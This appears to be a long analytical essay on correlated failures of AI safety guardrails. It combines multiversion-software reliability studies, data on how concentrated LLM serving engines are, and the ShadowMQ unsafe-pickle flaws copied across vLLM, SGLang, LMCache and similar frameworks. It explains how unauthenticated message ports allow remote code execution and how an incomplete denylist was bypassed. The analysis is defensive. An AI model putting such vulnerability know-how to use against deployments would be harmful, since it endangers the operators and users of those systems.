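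Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied systems that run several programs and take a majority vote. They assumed a population of programs that each fail on 2 inputs in 10,000, with no input causing more than a tenth of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure rate of the vote below one in a billion. Because some inputs were harder than others, it took 17. Voting can even raise the failure rate, because on an input that causes 60% of programs to fail, each extra pair of voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Guardrails avoid this particular problem if any one of them can block a request, but this produces more false alarms, since a harmless request then has to pass all of them.

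This model treats both programs as products of the same way of working. In Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, each program can come from a different method, with its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A or θ_B. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

chance that both fail = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

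A covariance can be negative. Suppose method A produces the filters described above, which miss 4% of plain requests and 64% of disguised ones. Method B produces filters that miss 11% of plain requests and 1% of disguised ones, perhaps because their makers trained them on disguises. Each kind of filter misses 10% of requests overall, but a pair with one of each kind misses only 0.46%, less than half the 1% expected if their failures were independent.

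Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could safely assume a negative covariance in a real system. They still expect different methods to beat repeated use of one method, provided that the individual programs are equally good. If method B is very different from method A but produces much worse filters, two filters from method A may let less through than one from each.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

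In N-version programming, several teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and compares their answers. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps. Engineers often calculated the reliability of such systems as if the versions failed independently.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not remove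 the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of use. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 inputs to cause joint failures. The difference was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

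Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and each of the shared faults Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar", as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

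The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and three former students objected that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming casual. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the researchers had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

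In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their own data came from faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA researchers had not tested for independence or published failure rates. Their 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left the programs little room to differ.

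A replication gives stronger support than any of these arguments. NASA led an experiment with 20 programs from four universities, using a development method close to the one at UCLA, and the results were again inconsistent with independent failures. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports the work, and its coauthors include both Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics.

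The objection about scale remains. The programs in the 1986 experiment had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson agreed that using students was a real weakness of all the university experiments. A serving framework is much larger and is written by professional developers. Still, some of its inputs are plausibly hard for any developer to handle. A tool-call parser, for example, has to cope with arguments that contain quotation marks or that the model left unfinished.

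In the same data, a single program failed on an average of about 700 of the million inputs. Two programs picked at random failed together on about 13, a figure calculated from the published tables. The second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 50. If the programs had failed independently, it would have cut them by a factor of nearly 2,000. Littlewood and colleagues note a similar result for groups of three programs that vote, which were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some of those groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular system will be more reliable.

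An operator therefore has to measure the system it actually runs. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 failure-free trials to be 99% confident that a failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000, and ten times as many for one in 10,000. For two guardrails, a trial is a harmful request and a failure is a miss by both. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical systems.

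Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make extra versions cheap (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). This removes the old objection about cost, but the versions can still fail on the same hard inputs.

### From one deployment to a hundred

If 100 organisations each run a safety control with a 1% chance of failing on any given day, an average of one control fails per day. That average is the same whether or not the organisations share software, because correlation between failures does not affect the expected total.

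Suppose 60 of them use the same guardrail library, every failure of their control comes from a fault in that library, and each fault reaches all 60 on the same day. The other 40 use unrelated software. The expected number of failures is still one per day, 0.6 from the group of 60 and 0.4 from the rest. But on 1% of days, or three or four times a year, at least 60 organisations lose their control at once.

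| | 100 unrelated controls | 60 share one component |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 66% |
| Days with ten or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Average of the squared number of failures | 2 | 37 |

Sharing the library makes days without failures more common, but many more organisations fail together when a failure does occur. The example is deliberately extreme. If only a tenth of the 60 organisations' failures came from the library (a β of 10%), the mass failure would happen about once every 1,000 days. If the library's maintainers released each version gradually and noticed the fault after ten organisations had installed it, ten would fail instead of 60.

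Whether the tail matters more than the average depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each failure costs its owner €10,000 and affects nobody else, the expected total is €10,000 a day in both columns, and an insurer with large enough reserves could be indifferent between them. But 60 failures at once are often worse than 60 spread over two months. The few engineers who can repair the library have to help everyone at the same time. Customers can't turn to a competitor whose assistant is still protected. An attacker who finds the gap can use one method against 60 targets. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, sharing would make the expected harm about 18 times as large, as the last row of the table implies.

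The shared component would be safer if a single failure anywhere were enough to cause a catastrophe, for example because one compromised organisation gave an attacker access to all the others. The relevant risk would then be the chance of at least one failure, which is 63% a day with unrelated controls and 34% with the shared component. Birman and Schneider raised this worry about diverse networks.

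Failures can be correlated across the layers of a deployment without being correlated across deployments, and vice versa. A hundred deployments might all run the same two guardrails, which might fail independently of each other. A fault in one guardrail then affects every deployment on the same day, but the other still works. Or each deployment might use a different pair of guardrails and run both on a server of its own. Each deployment is then likely to lose both guardrails together, but on a different day from the others.

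The two kinds of correlation can also combine. Suppose 60 organisations share the same two controls, each of which is out of action on 1% of days. If the two controls fail independently, all 60 organisations lose both at once about every 27 years. With a β of 10% between the controls, this happens about every two and a half years. The correlation across layers determines how often both controls fail together, and the correlation across deployments determines how many organisations are affected when they do. A report from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, similarly treats common-cause failures across reactor units separately from which components to group together when modelling such failures.

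Estimating correlation across layers takes different data from estimating it across organisations. An operator can measure correlation across layers by sending the same harmful requests through both controls and counting how many get past both. Sending more requests won't measure correlation across organisations, which requires knowing who runs which version, when they upgrade and when their controls have failed. The test can also miss common causes inside the operator's own stack. Run on today's release, it measures how often both controls miss a hard request while the software works, but not how often a future update will disable both.

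## How concentrated AI serving software is

The argument's premises are that a few components serve most deployments and that safety controls depend on those components. Testing the first premise properly would require knowing which software every organisation runs and how many requests it handles. Published figures instead count things such as downloads, open servers, or files of code that mention a package. All of them show a few packages far ahead of the rest, but the leading packages differ from one measure to another.

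### Downloads, stars and public code

In July 2026, vLLM had more than 86,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to Luu. Each month, users installed it with pip more than 5.6 million times and downloaded more than 2.5 million container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

A star is a bookmark that shows a programmer was once interested in a project. Someone who stops using the software has no reason to remove the star.

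Install counts are a closer measure of use, but they don't show how many organisations use the software. Many companies test their software automatically after every change, and a test machine that starts empty may install vLLM each time. A company can also download one image and start it on a thousand servers, which adds only one to the total. The total also can't be used to work out vLLM's share unless the other engines publish figures gathered in the same way.

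*Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati et al., 2026) searched GitHub for Python files that import vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, LMDeploy or FlashInfer. It excluded unpopular projects, projects with no activity in the past year and projects with only one contributor. vLLM was the most widely adopted of the five, and few projects used more than one. This is weak evidence that failures would be correlated across layers, since a developer who already has one engine will probably run a guard model on it too.

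The method misses private code, which presumably includes most commercial deployments. It also misses applications that send requests to a vLLM server over the network, because they don't need to import vLLM.

### What internet scans count

Scans of the public internet show a different leader, Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched for 15 products using FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They identified each product by features such as its usual port number, the title of its web page or a phrase in its replies. As of 20 April 2025, they had found 320,102 public services. Ollama accounted for 155,423 of them. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often attach to Ollama, had 37,242, and vLLM had 6,077.

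The Herfindahl-Hirschman index summarizes such a list as the sum of the squared percentage shares. Ollama's 48.6% contributes about 2,360 points, Open WebUI's 11.6% contributes 135, and vLLM's 1.9% contributes 4. The total for all 15 products is 2,738, just above the usual threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. About 3.7 equally large products would produce the same index (10,000 divided by 2,738).

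But the result depends heavily on which products are counted. Only seven of the 15 are engines or model servers in Hou and colleagues' classification. The others include chat interfaces, the image generator ComfyUI, and Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool that may not be used with language models. Someone who runs Open WebUI on top of Ollama can be counted twice. If only the seven engines and servers are counted, Ollama's share is 90% and the index is 8,146. The 15 products do not include SGLang or TensorRT-LLM.

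The count of Ollama servers is also doubtful. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) probed every IPv4 address (the older, still very common kind of internet address) daily for a year. They counted only machines that gave a valid Ollama reply. Their highest daily count was 16,821, on 25 April 2025. FOFA's figure from five days earlier was nine times as large. A likely explanation is that a search index keeps entries for servers that have since disappeared. Xu and colleagues found 152,137 different addresses over the year, but only about 13,000 were live on an average day.

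Replacing FOFA's figure for Ollama with the live count changes the index a great deal:

| | Ollama count from FOFA (155,423) | Ollama count from live probes (16,821) |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 products | 2,738 | 1,268 |
| Seven engines and model servers | 8,146 | 3,126 |

An index below 1,500 conventionally means low concentration, so the same scan can support opposite conclusions depending on which Ollama count is used. The right-hand column probably understates Ollama's share, because the counts for the other 14 products still come from FOFA and may be inflated too. Engines and model servers look highly concentrated with either count.

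Even an accurate scan would cover an unrepresentative group of servers. Ollama has no built-in password check, the standard way of running its official container opens it to outside connections, and many tutorials tell users to allow such connections. A vLLM server that a company keeps behind a firewall and a gateway does not appear in the scan.

Many of the servers that appear in scans look like experiments or hobby projects. In Xu and colleagues' data, 26% of the addresses were live on only one day, and the median was five days. The most common model was smollm2:135m, a 271-megabyte file, tiny for a language model. Few of these machines seem to be in people's homes, though. Among the addresses with a registered host name, 57% appeared to belong to cloud or hosting companies and about 15% to home internet connections. A scan also counts each address once, regardless of how many people use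 the service behind it.

These servers are the wrong sample for studying safety controls. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. An operator who hasn't set a password probably hasn't installed a guard model either, and so has few controls that could fail.

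Xu and colleagues also recorded 313 versions of Ollama, the most common of which accounted for only 6.5% of the observations. If each version counted as a separate product, the index would be below 400. However, the versions vary largely because operators neglect to upgrade. For each of five known flaws, at most 2.9% of the servers running an affected version had been upgraded by the end of the study.

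Runpod (2026), which rents out graphics processors, reports that vLLM powers 40% of the language-model endpoints on its platform. The data come from Runpod's own infrastructure, which more than 500,000 developers and companies use, according to *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative* (Daniels, 2026). A 40% share alone contributes 1,600 points to the index. If no other engine is larger, the index for Runpod must lie between 1,600 and 3,600, reaching 3,600 only if a second engine also has 40% and a third has the remaining 20%. Runpod's customers rent processors and run models themselves, so they may not resemble a bank with its own data centre. The 40% share is still the best figure for the first premise because it covers running services, including private ones.

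### Fewer engines, and two companies behind them

The number of serious alternatives seems to be shrinking. Hugging Face has put TGI, the engine it had used for its own chat service, into maintenance mode, according to the engine's documentation, *Text Generation Inference*. The company will accept only small fixes and improvements, and it recommends vLLM and SGLang instead, or llama.cpp and MLX for local use.

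Amazon Web Services (AWS) is also shifting its effort from its own inference library to a plugin that runs vLLM on its AI chips. AWS will limit future releases of the library to critical security fixes, according to *Announcing maintenance mode for NxD Inference and NxD Core Inference APIs*. Customers who use these chips will share more of their software with vLLM users on other hardware.

One reason for the convergence is the work each new model requires. An engine needs code for the model's architecture, its chat format and its tool calls, and fast kernels for each kind of chip. Developers of models and chips have good reason to do this work first for the engine with the most users, and that support then attracts more users. *Inferact Launched* (Mo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes vLLM's position in these terms. In January, it counted more than 500 supported model architectures and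 200 types of accelerator. By July, Luu's figures were more than 1,000 architectures and 600 types of accelerator.

Mo and colleagues founded Inferact to develop vLLM, and had raised $150 million at a valuation of $800 million by January 2026. Two of SGLang's leading developers founded a similar company, RadixArk, which raised $100 million at a valuation of $400 million. The money might make shared faults rarer by paying for testing that volunteers could not afford. It also gives each company a reason to call its engine the standard. In its launch announcement, RadixArk lists Google, Microsoft, Oracle, LinkedIn and xAI among SGLang's users and says that SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors.

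Lists of named users are good evidence that an organisation has used a package somewhere. They don't show whether the package is used for the company's main product, an internal experiment or a service for outside customers, and they omit users who haven't agreed to be named. A company can also appear on both engines' lists. The lists therefore can't be used to calculate market shares, but they show that vLLM has a substantial rival.

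### Cloud inventories

Security companies that inspect their customers' cloud accounts can find software that internet scans can't reach. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) draws on hundreds of thousands of cloud environments, at least 90% of which contained self-hosted AI software. At least 63% of organisations hosted models themselves.

At least 68% of the organisations that hosted models had received some of them inside other companies' software, and 18% had received all of them that way. About one in nine organisations in the whole sample therefore run models only because a product they installed contains them. Staff at these organisations may not know that they have an inference engine, or which version it is.

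Wiz treats these figures as lower bounds, not as a measure of worldwide adoption. The report doesn't break them down by serving framework, so it shows how common self-hosting is but not how concentrated it is among a few frameworks.

It casts doubt on a strong version of the first premise. At least 81% of organisations used managed AI services, where the provider runs the model, so a typical organisation may use a self-hosted model in one product and a managed one in another. A vLLM fault would affect the managed service only if the provider also ran vLLM, and customers usually can't tell whether it does.

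Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM, an AI gateway, is present in 36% of cloud environments. That is a large share for one open-source package, and it makes LiteLLM the best-documented candidate for a shared component that holds safety controls. But LiteLLM is also a Python library that translates requests between different suppliers' formats, and a copy that is present may only do that for a single program, or may not be used at all. A smaller share of environments send customer traffic through LiteLLM, and a still smaller share use it to call guardrails.

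### What the engines have in common

Two organisations with different engines may still depend on the same packages. A dependency graph, a map of which packages depend on which others, can show this, including packages that nobody chose directly. It usually can't show whether a program ever runs the shared code, and it misses functions that developers copied from another project without listing that project as a dependency.

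Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, listed every package that the public code for 52 open-source language models imported, then looked up the packages' known flaws in a vulnerability database from the security company Snyk. Of the 482 packages they found, 60% appeared in only one repository and 11% in more than ten. PyTorch, the library that does the numerical work for most AI research code, appeared in more than 40 of the 52 repositories.

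They summarised this with a Gini coefficient of 0.63. The coefficient would be 0 if every package were equally common and approaches 1 as a few packages account for nearly all use. Unlike the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, it describes packages that do different jobs and don't compete. A high value means that many projects rely on the same few packages, which is more relevant here than market share.

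Of the 33 repositories that specified which versions of their dependencies to install, 25 allowed at least one version with a known flaw. Exact version numbers helped only somewhat, as 20% pointed to a flawed version, compared with 29% of the looser ranges. Hugging Face's Transformers library was the worst case, with known flaws in 18 of the 22 versions that the repositories specified.

The flaws took a median of 56 months to go from first release to public disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a code change that dealt with a vulnerability. When maintainers did update a flawed package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the repaired version's release.

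These results apply only partly to serving software. The repositories contain code that accompanied models, many of them from before 2022, and not the systems that answer customers. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 71% of all the flaws, but Django is a web framework and Ansible is a tool for configuring servers. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a project can import a package without calling the flawed function. The study is good evidence that AI projects share a small core of packages and often neglect them, but not that a typical serving stack can be attacked through them. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), which maps whole applications as well as models, also finds that many of them reuse the same popular libraries.

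PyTorch is the clearest case of a shared foundation. Liu and colleagues describe a critical flaw, CVE-2025-32434, in the function PyTorch uses to load model files. In versions up to 2.5.1, a malicious file could run an attacker's code even in a mode that users had thought safe. Any engine that used this function to load files from outside sources was potentially exposed, even if its developers had written their own scheduler and parsers. Engines that don't use PyTorch, such as the C and C++ program llama.cpp, are not exposed to flaws in PyTorch.

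SGLang and vLLM can both use FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels. In Majidi and colleagues' data, FlashInfer was the package that developers most often combined with another framework. That probably understates how widely it is used, because someone who installs vLLM can get FlashInfer without mentioning it in their own code.

How much of this layer two operators share depends on the model and the chip. The list of kernels for Kimi K3 in vLLM (2026) includes FlashKDA for one kind of attention, TRTLLM-Gen and DeepGEMM for other parts of the model on Nvidia chips, and a separate set, FlyDSL, for AMD chips. An operator with AMD chips would therefore avoid some errors in the Nvidia kernels without changing engine. Operators that run different engines on the same Nvidia chips might still share those errors.

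Many engines also share the code that defines a model's layers and how they connect. Hugging Face writes that TGI started a trend of engines relying on the model definitions in Transformers, and that vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. An error in a shared definition could produce the same wrong output in both engines, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The engines' developers still write their own versions for some models. For example, vLLM has separate implementations of Kimi K3 for Nvidia and AMD chips.

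Tokenizers follow a similar pattern, because Transformers loads many of them too. Transformers was by far the most used model-loading library in the public projects that *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) examined. Even if every engine had its own tokenizer code, engines running the same model would still share the vocabulary file that its developer publishes. A mistake in that file reaches everyone who runs the model.

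### What the frontier labs run

A few large AI companies probably answer more requests than all self-hosted servers combined. If these companies use private engines, the first premise could be true when counting organisations but false when counting requests.

The public record is clearest for Moonshot. According to vLLM, Moonshot's engineers presented their large-scale use of the software at a conference in 2024 and later described serving online traffic with strict targets for speed and reliability. The company also wrote the code that lets vLLM reuse cached prompts for Kimi K3. Its production software is more than the public release of vLLM, because Moonshot combines it with Mooncake, a system that helps split the work of reading prompts and writing answers between different machines.

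DeepSeek said in April 2025 that it had built its inference engine on an early copy of vLLM and then changed it heavily. The engine may therefore share vLLM's older faults but not those introduced in recent releases. The evidence that xAI uses SGLang is a statement by its co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who called SGLang "a crucial part of the infrastructure at xAI". He made the statement in RadixArk's launch announcement, as an investor in that company, and used the past tense.

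RadixArk names Google as a user of SGLang, and Luu thanks employees of both Google and Meta for their work on vLLM's tests. This doesn't show that Gemini or Meta's own assistant runs on either engine, because both companies have many teams and Google also sells cloud computing to customers who want to run these engines.

OpenAI publishes commands for running its open-weight models with vLLM and SGLang, but these are for people who download the models and don't show what software runs ChatGPT. Mo and colleagues list "frontier labs" among vLLM's users but don't name any.

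Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. One of its serving bugs in 2025 came from Google's compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chip. So a private serving engine can still depend on another company's software at a lower level.

RadixArk claims in its sales pitch that only a handful of companies have the most sophisticated infrastructure and that newer labs must rebuild theirs from scratch. This suggests that in-house systems are common among the leading AI companies. If so, a faulty vLLM release could affect thousands of organisations but not the most popular assistants. A fault in one of the in-house systems could affect even more people, but the failure would be limited to a single supplier.

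The first premise therefore looks sound for organisations that serve open-weight models on their own or rented machines, where two engines lead and share much of their underlying software. Lists of users and download counts don't contain the information about the largest providers needed to extend the premise to "most AI use".

### Whether safety controls run on the same software

The second premise needs different data, because safety controls can run outside even a widely used engine. None of the counts above includes guardrail libraries or guard models. Hou and colleagues' list of 15 products contains no dedicated guardrail, and only five of the 158 API functions they catalogued concern content moderation. Wiz's figure for LiteLLM comes closest, but it measures software to which operators can attach guardrails, not the guardrails themselves.

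Activation probes and the filters that a gateway calls depend on the serving software by design. An operator could run a guard model on a different engine from the assistant's, but using the one already installed is more convenient.

It is harder to tell whether a remote guardrail shares serving software with the model it checks. If a company runs its model on vLLM and sends text to a supplier such as Gray Swan for checking, a faulty update to the company's own copy of vLLM wouldn't break the check. But if the supplier also serves its classifiers with vLLM, both could install the same faulty release in the same week. The company can find out only by asking which engine and version the supplier runs, and how soon it installs updates.

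## Security flaws copied from one serving framework to another

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, described the same flaw in six AI serving projects and found that developers had copied some of the flawed code from one project to another. Oligo called the pattern ShadowMQ.

### How a message can run code

A large model often needs several chips, and sometimes several machines, so a serving framework usually runs as a group of programs. One program schedules requests and sends instructions to the others. Many frameworks send these instructions with ZeroMQ, a widely used messaging library.

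To send a Python object over a network, such as a request with its tokens and settings, the sender has to turn it into bytes and the receiver has to rebuild it. Python comes with a tool for this called pickle. A pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as the data, and Python carries out those instructions as it reads them, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. Whoever writes the message can therefore include instructions that do something other than rebuild the object.

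Inspecting the rebuilt object doesn't protect the receiver, because the instructions have already run by then. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, the serving framework LMDeploy checked that a message was of the expected type only after unpickling it. Version 0.16.0 fixed the flaw.

Pickle poses little risk between trusted programs that nobody else can reach. The ShadowMQ frameworks used it on network ports that accepted messages without verifying who sent them, so anyone who could connect could run code on the machine.

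### Where the copies came from

Oligo first found the flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack received messages with `recv_pyobj`, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library that accepts a message and unpickles it. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Max Server, from the AI software company Modular. Oligo also lists Sarathi-Serve, a research framework from Microsoft, as vulnerable.

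The evidence of copying is clearest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". The adapted code included the unsafe unpickling. Modular borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang for its server, so the flaw had passed through at least two sets of developers before reaching it.

Oligo doesn't identify a source file for the code in Llama Stack, TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve. The Hacker News (2025) called Meta's flaw the root cause of the others, but it was only the first that Oligo found, not necessarily the first written. Some of these teams may have made the mistake independently, much as Knight and Leveson's students made the same errors without talking to one another. `recv_pyobj` is the easiest way to receive a Python object, and Oligo notes that documentation rarely warns about it and that code-writing AI tools tend to repeat common examples, safe or not.

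### Four repairs

Oligo's timeline runs from October 2024 to June 2025. The four projects that responded did so in quite different ways:

| Date | Project | Response | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Llama Stack | JSON, a text format for plain data, instead of pickle | Nothing of this kind, because JSON can't carry instructions |
| May 2025 | vLLM | A new engine, V1, as the default | The old engine, V0, for anyone still using it across several machines |
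| May 2025 | TensorRT-LLM | A check (HMAC) that the sender knows a secret key | A sender who has the key can still run code |
| June 2025 | Modular Max | msgpack, a compact data format, instead of pickle | Nothing of this kind, unless a developer puts pickled data inside msgpack |

Oligo counts vLLM's flaw as fixed, but the maintainers wrote in their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), that they "decided not to fix this issue". V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, the flaw affected only models split across several machines, and fixing it would have required extensive changes to code that was being phased out. They advised anyone still using that setup to keep it on a secure network. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first version without the flaw.

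That was a reasonable decision for most users, who got the safe engine by upgrading. It didn't help operators who had pinned an older version or switched V0 back on. It also didn't help projects that had already copied the V0 code, because an improvement in vLLM doesn't reach a copy until someone copies it over by hand.

### The same mistake in new places

vLLM had already made the mistake elsewhere. It can connect to Mooncake, which Moonshot uses in production. In March 2025, OSV's *GHSA-x3m8-f7g5-qhm7* (2025) described an unsafe pickle port in that connection. Six weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) reported a similar one in the same integration, this time listening on every network interface. Even within one project, finding the first flaw hadn't led straight to the second.

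SGLang has had the most trouble. When Oligo published its account, the maintainers had acknowledged the problem but had not fully fixed it. In March 2026, CERT/CC disclosed two more unprotected pickle ports, one in SGLang's multimodal generation module and one in a system that encodes inputs on separate machines. Version 0.5.10 fixed both.

In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described new flaws in SGLang's multimodal mode. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported the familiar combination of ZeroMQ, pickle and no password in a backup feature for models spread over many chips. In both cases, CERT/CC had no patch to recommend and had received no reply from the maintainers.

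Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, again without patches. One was in code where SGLang had kept pickle and relied on a denylist, a list of things a message may not do, to block dangerous instructions. The list was incomplete, so the safeguard could be bypassed. By then the maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, but a setting that kept pickle for internal messages was still on by default.

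It is unclear whether SGLang's developers have finished removing pickle. Action1's *CVE-2026-14890* lists a patch for the backup feature. SGLang has since reached version 1.0, and its *Environment Variables*, a long list of the settings an operator can change, does not include the old pickle setting. The developers may have removed both pickle and the setting, or they may only have left the setting off the list.

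Smaller frameworks have had the flaw too. PT Security's *PT-2026-34754 · Kvcache Ai · Transformers* (2026) describes it in KTransformers, and version 0.5.4 fixes it.

### LMCache, October 2026

LMCache is an add-on for serving frameworks such as vLLM that stores key-value caches and shares them between the programs running a model. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that the other programs reach through ZeroMQ. The security company JFrog disclosed on 7 October 2026 that an attacker could run code by sending this server a single message, without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), which reports JFrog's advisory, identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-105192 and credits Yuval Moravchick of JFrog with discovering it.

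The flaw had been in LMCache since version 0.3.9, released in October 2025, a year after Meta repaired Llama Stack and about a month before Oligo published its account. LMCache already used msgpack, the format Modular had adopted as its repair. But LMCache's messages could include a special type of data that the server unpickled, which reintroduced the danger.

By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, and LMCache running inside a single vLLM process doesn't open the port. The risk arises when several machines share one cache, because the operator must then make the port reachable from other machines. LMCache's example deployment for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, did this by having the server listen on every network interface.

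There was no patch on the day of the disclosure, but OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reports that one was available by 16 October. Version 0.5.6 removes pickle and accepts only data types on an approved list. This is safer than SGLang's list of forbidden types because it refuses any type the developers forgot to list. The example deployments now listen only locally, and the official containers no longer run as root, the account with full administrative rights. The new version also changes the message format, so operators probably have to upgrade the cache server at the same time as the programs that use it.

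Operators who patched in October may have more to fix. The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user posted six more reports about LMCache, alleging among other things that outsiders could read different customers' cached data. The maintainers had not confirmed any of the reports when The Hacker News covered them.

### Whether the flaws reached many users at once

ShadowMQ only partly supports the third premise, that faults reach many users at about the same time. Several frameworks had the flaw at once, but researchers disclosed it one framework at a time over many months. An operator who ran the assistant on one engine and the guard model on another could usually have fixed the flaw in one before learning of it in the other.

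An attacker could have found the other flaws during that delay. Meta's repair was public in October 2024, seven months before the vLLM disclosure in Oligo's timeline, and it showed what kind of code to look for. Searching the other frameworks at that point, as Oligo later did, would have given an attacker working flaws in several of them at once. Such searches are also getting easier. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that researchers at Wiz used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to search the LiteLLM gateway's code for places where user input could run as a program, and that they found several problems. An attacker with a similar tool could probably check a dozen frameworks for one known mistake in much less time than Oligo needed.

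Most installations with the flawed code weren't exposed. vLLM was exposed only if the operator ran the old engine on several machines. The SGLang flaws involving pickle ports were exposed only when optional features were turned on, and LMCache's only when other machines could reach the port. Two companies running the same version could therefore face different risks.

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet and reports that some clearly belonged to working inference servers. It identified the ports by the greeting that ZeroMQ programs send when they connect. The count is a poor estimate of how many servers were vulnerable, because many programs unrelated to AI use ZeroMQ, and a ZeroMQ program that avoids pickle doesn't have this flaw.

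Severity scores also vary partly because scorers disagree about exposure. vLLM's flaw is scored 8.0 out of 10, based on an attacker who is already on a neighbouring network and has some access rights. LMCache's is scored 9.8, but JFrog gives that score for a server that other machines can reach. The Hacker News lists two scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

However, copied settings can make operators' exposure similar again. Operators who started from LMCache's Kubernetes example would all have had the port open, whatever else differed between them. A firewall might still have blocked access from the internet, but it wouldn't have stopped an intruder who had already taken over another machine on the same internal network. Birman and Schneider argue for standard configurations, but copying one helps everyone only if it is safe.

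There is little evidence that anyone has used these flaws in an attack. Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max, but only in its own tests. Arawa's *CVE-2026-7301* (2026), which tracks the public record of one of SGLang's May flaws, lists exploitation as "none", though that entry dates from the day of the disclosure. Action1 found no verified public exploitation of the July flaw in the backup feature. Attacks could have gone unnoticed, since JFrog's advisory gives operators no way to tell whether someone has already broken into an LMCache server.

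In August 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ray, a related framework for spreading Python and machine-learning work over many machines, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) explains that the flaw works through a developer's web browser and mainly threatens development and testing machines, so it isn't another case of ShadowMQ. A repaired version of Ray had been available since the flaw became public nine months earlier, but operators who hadn't upgraded were still exposed.

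### The comparison with Log4Shell

Log4Shell, the flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021, fits the third premise much better. Log4j treated certain text as an instruction to fetch something from another machine, which could let an attacker run their own code. The attacker only had to get a program to log such text, and programs log much of what outsiders send them. The text could pass through a firewall in an ordinary web request and take effect on a machine that the attacker could not contact directly.

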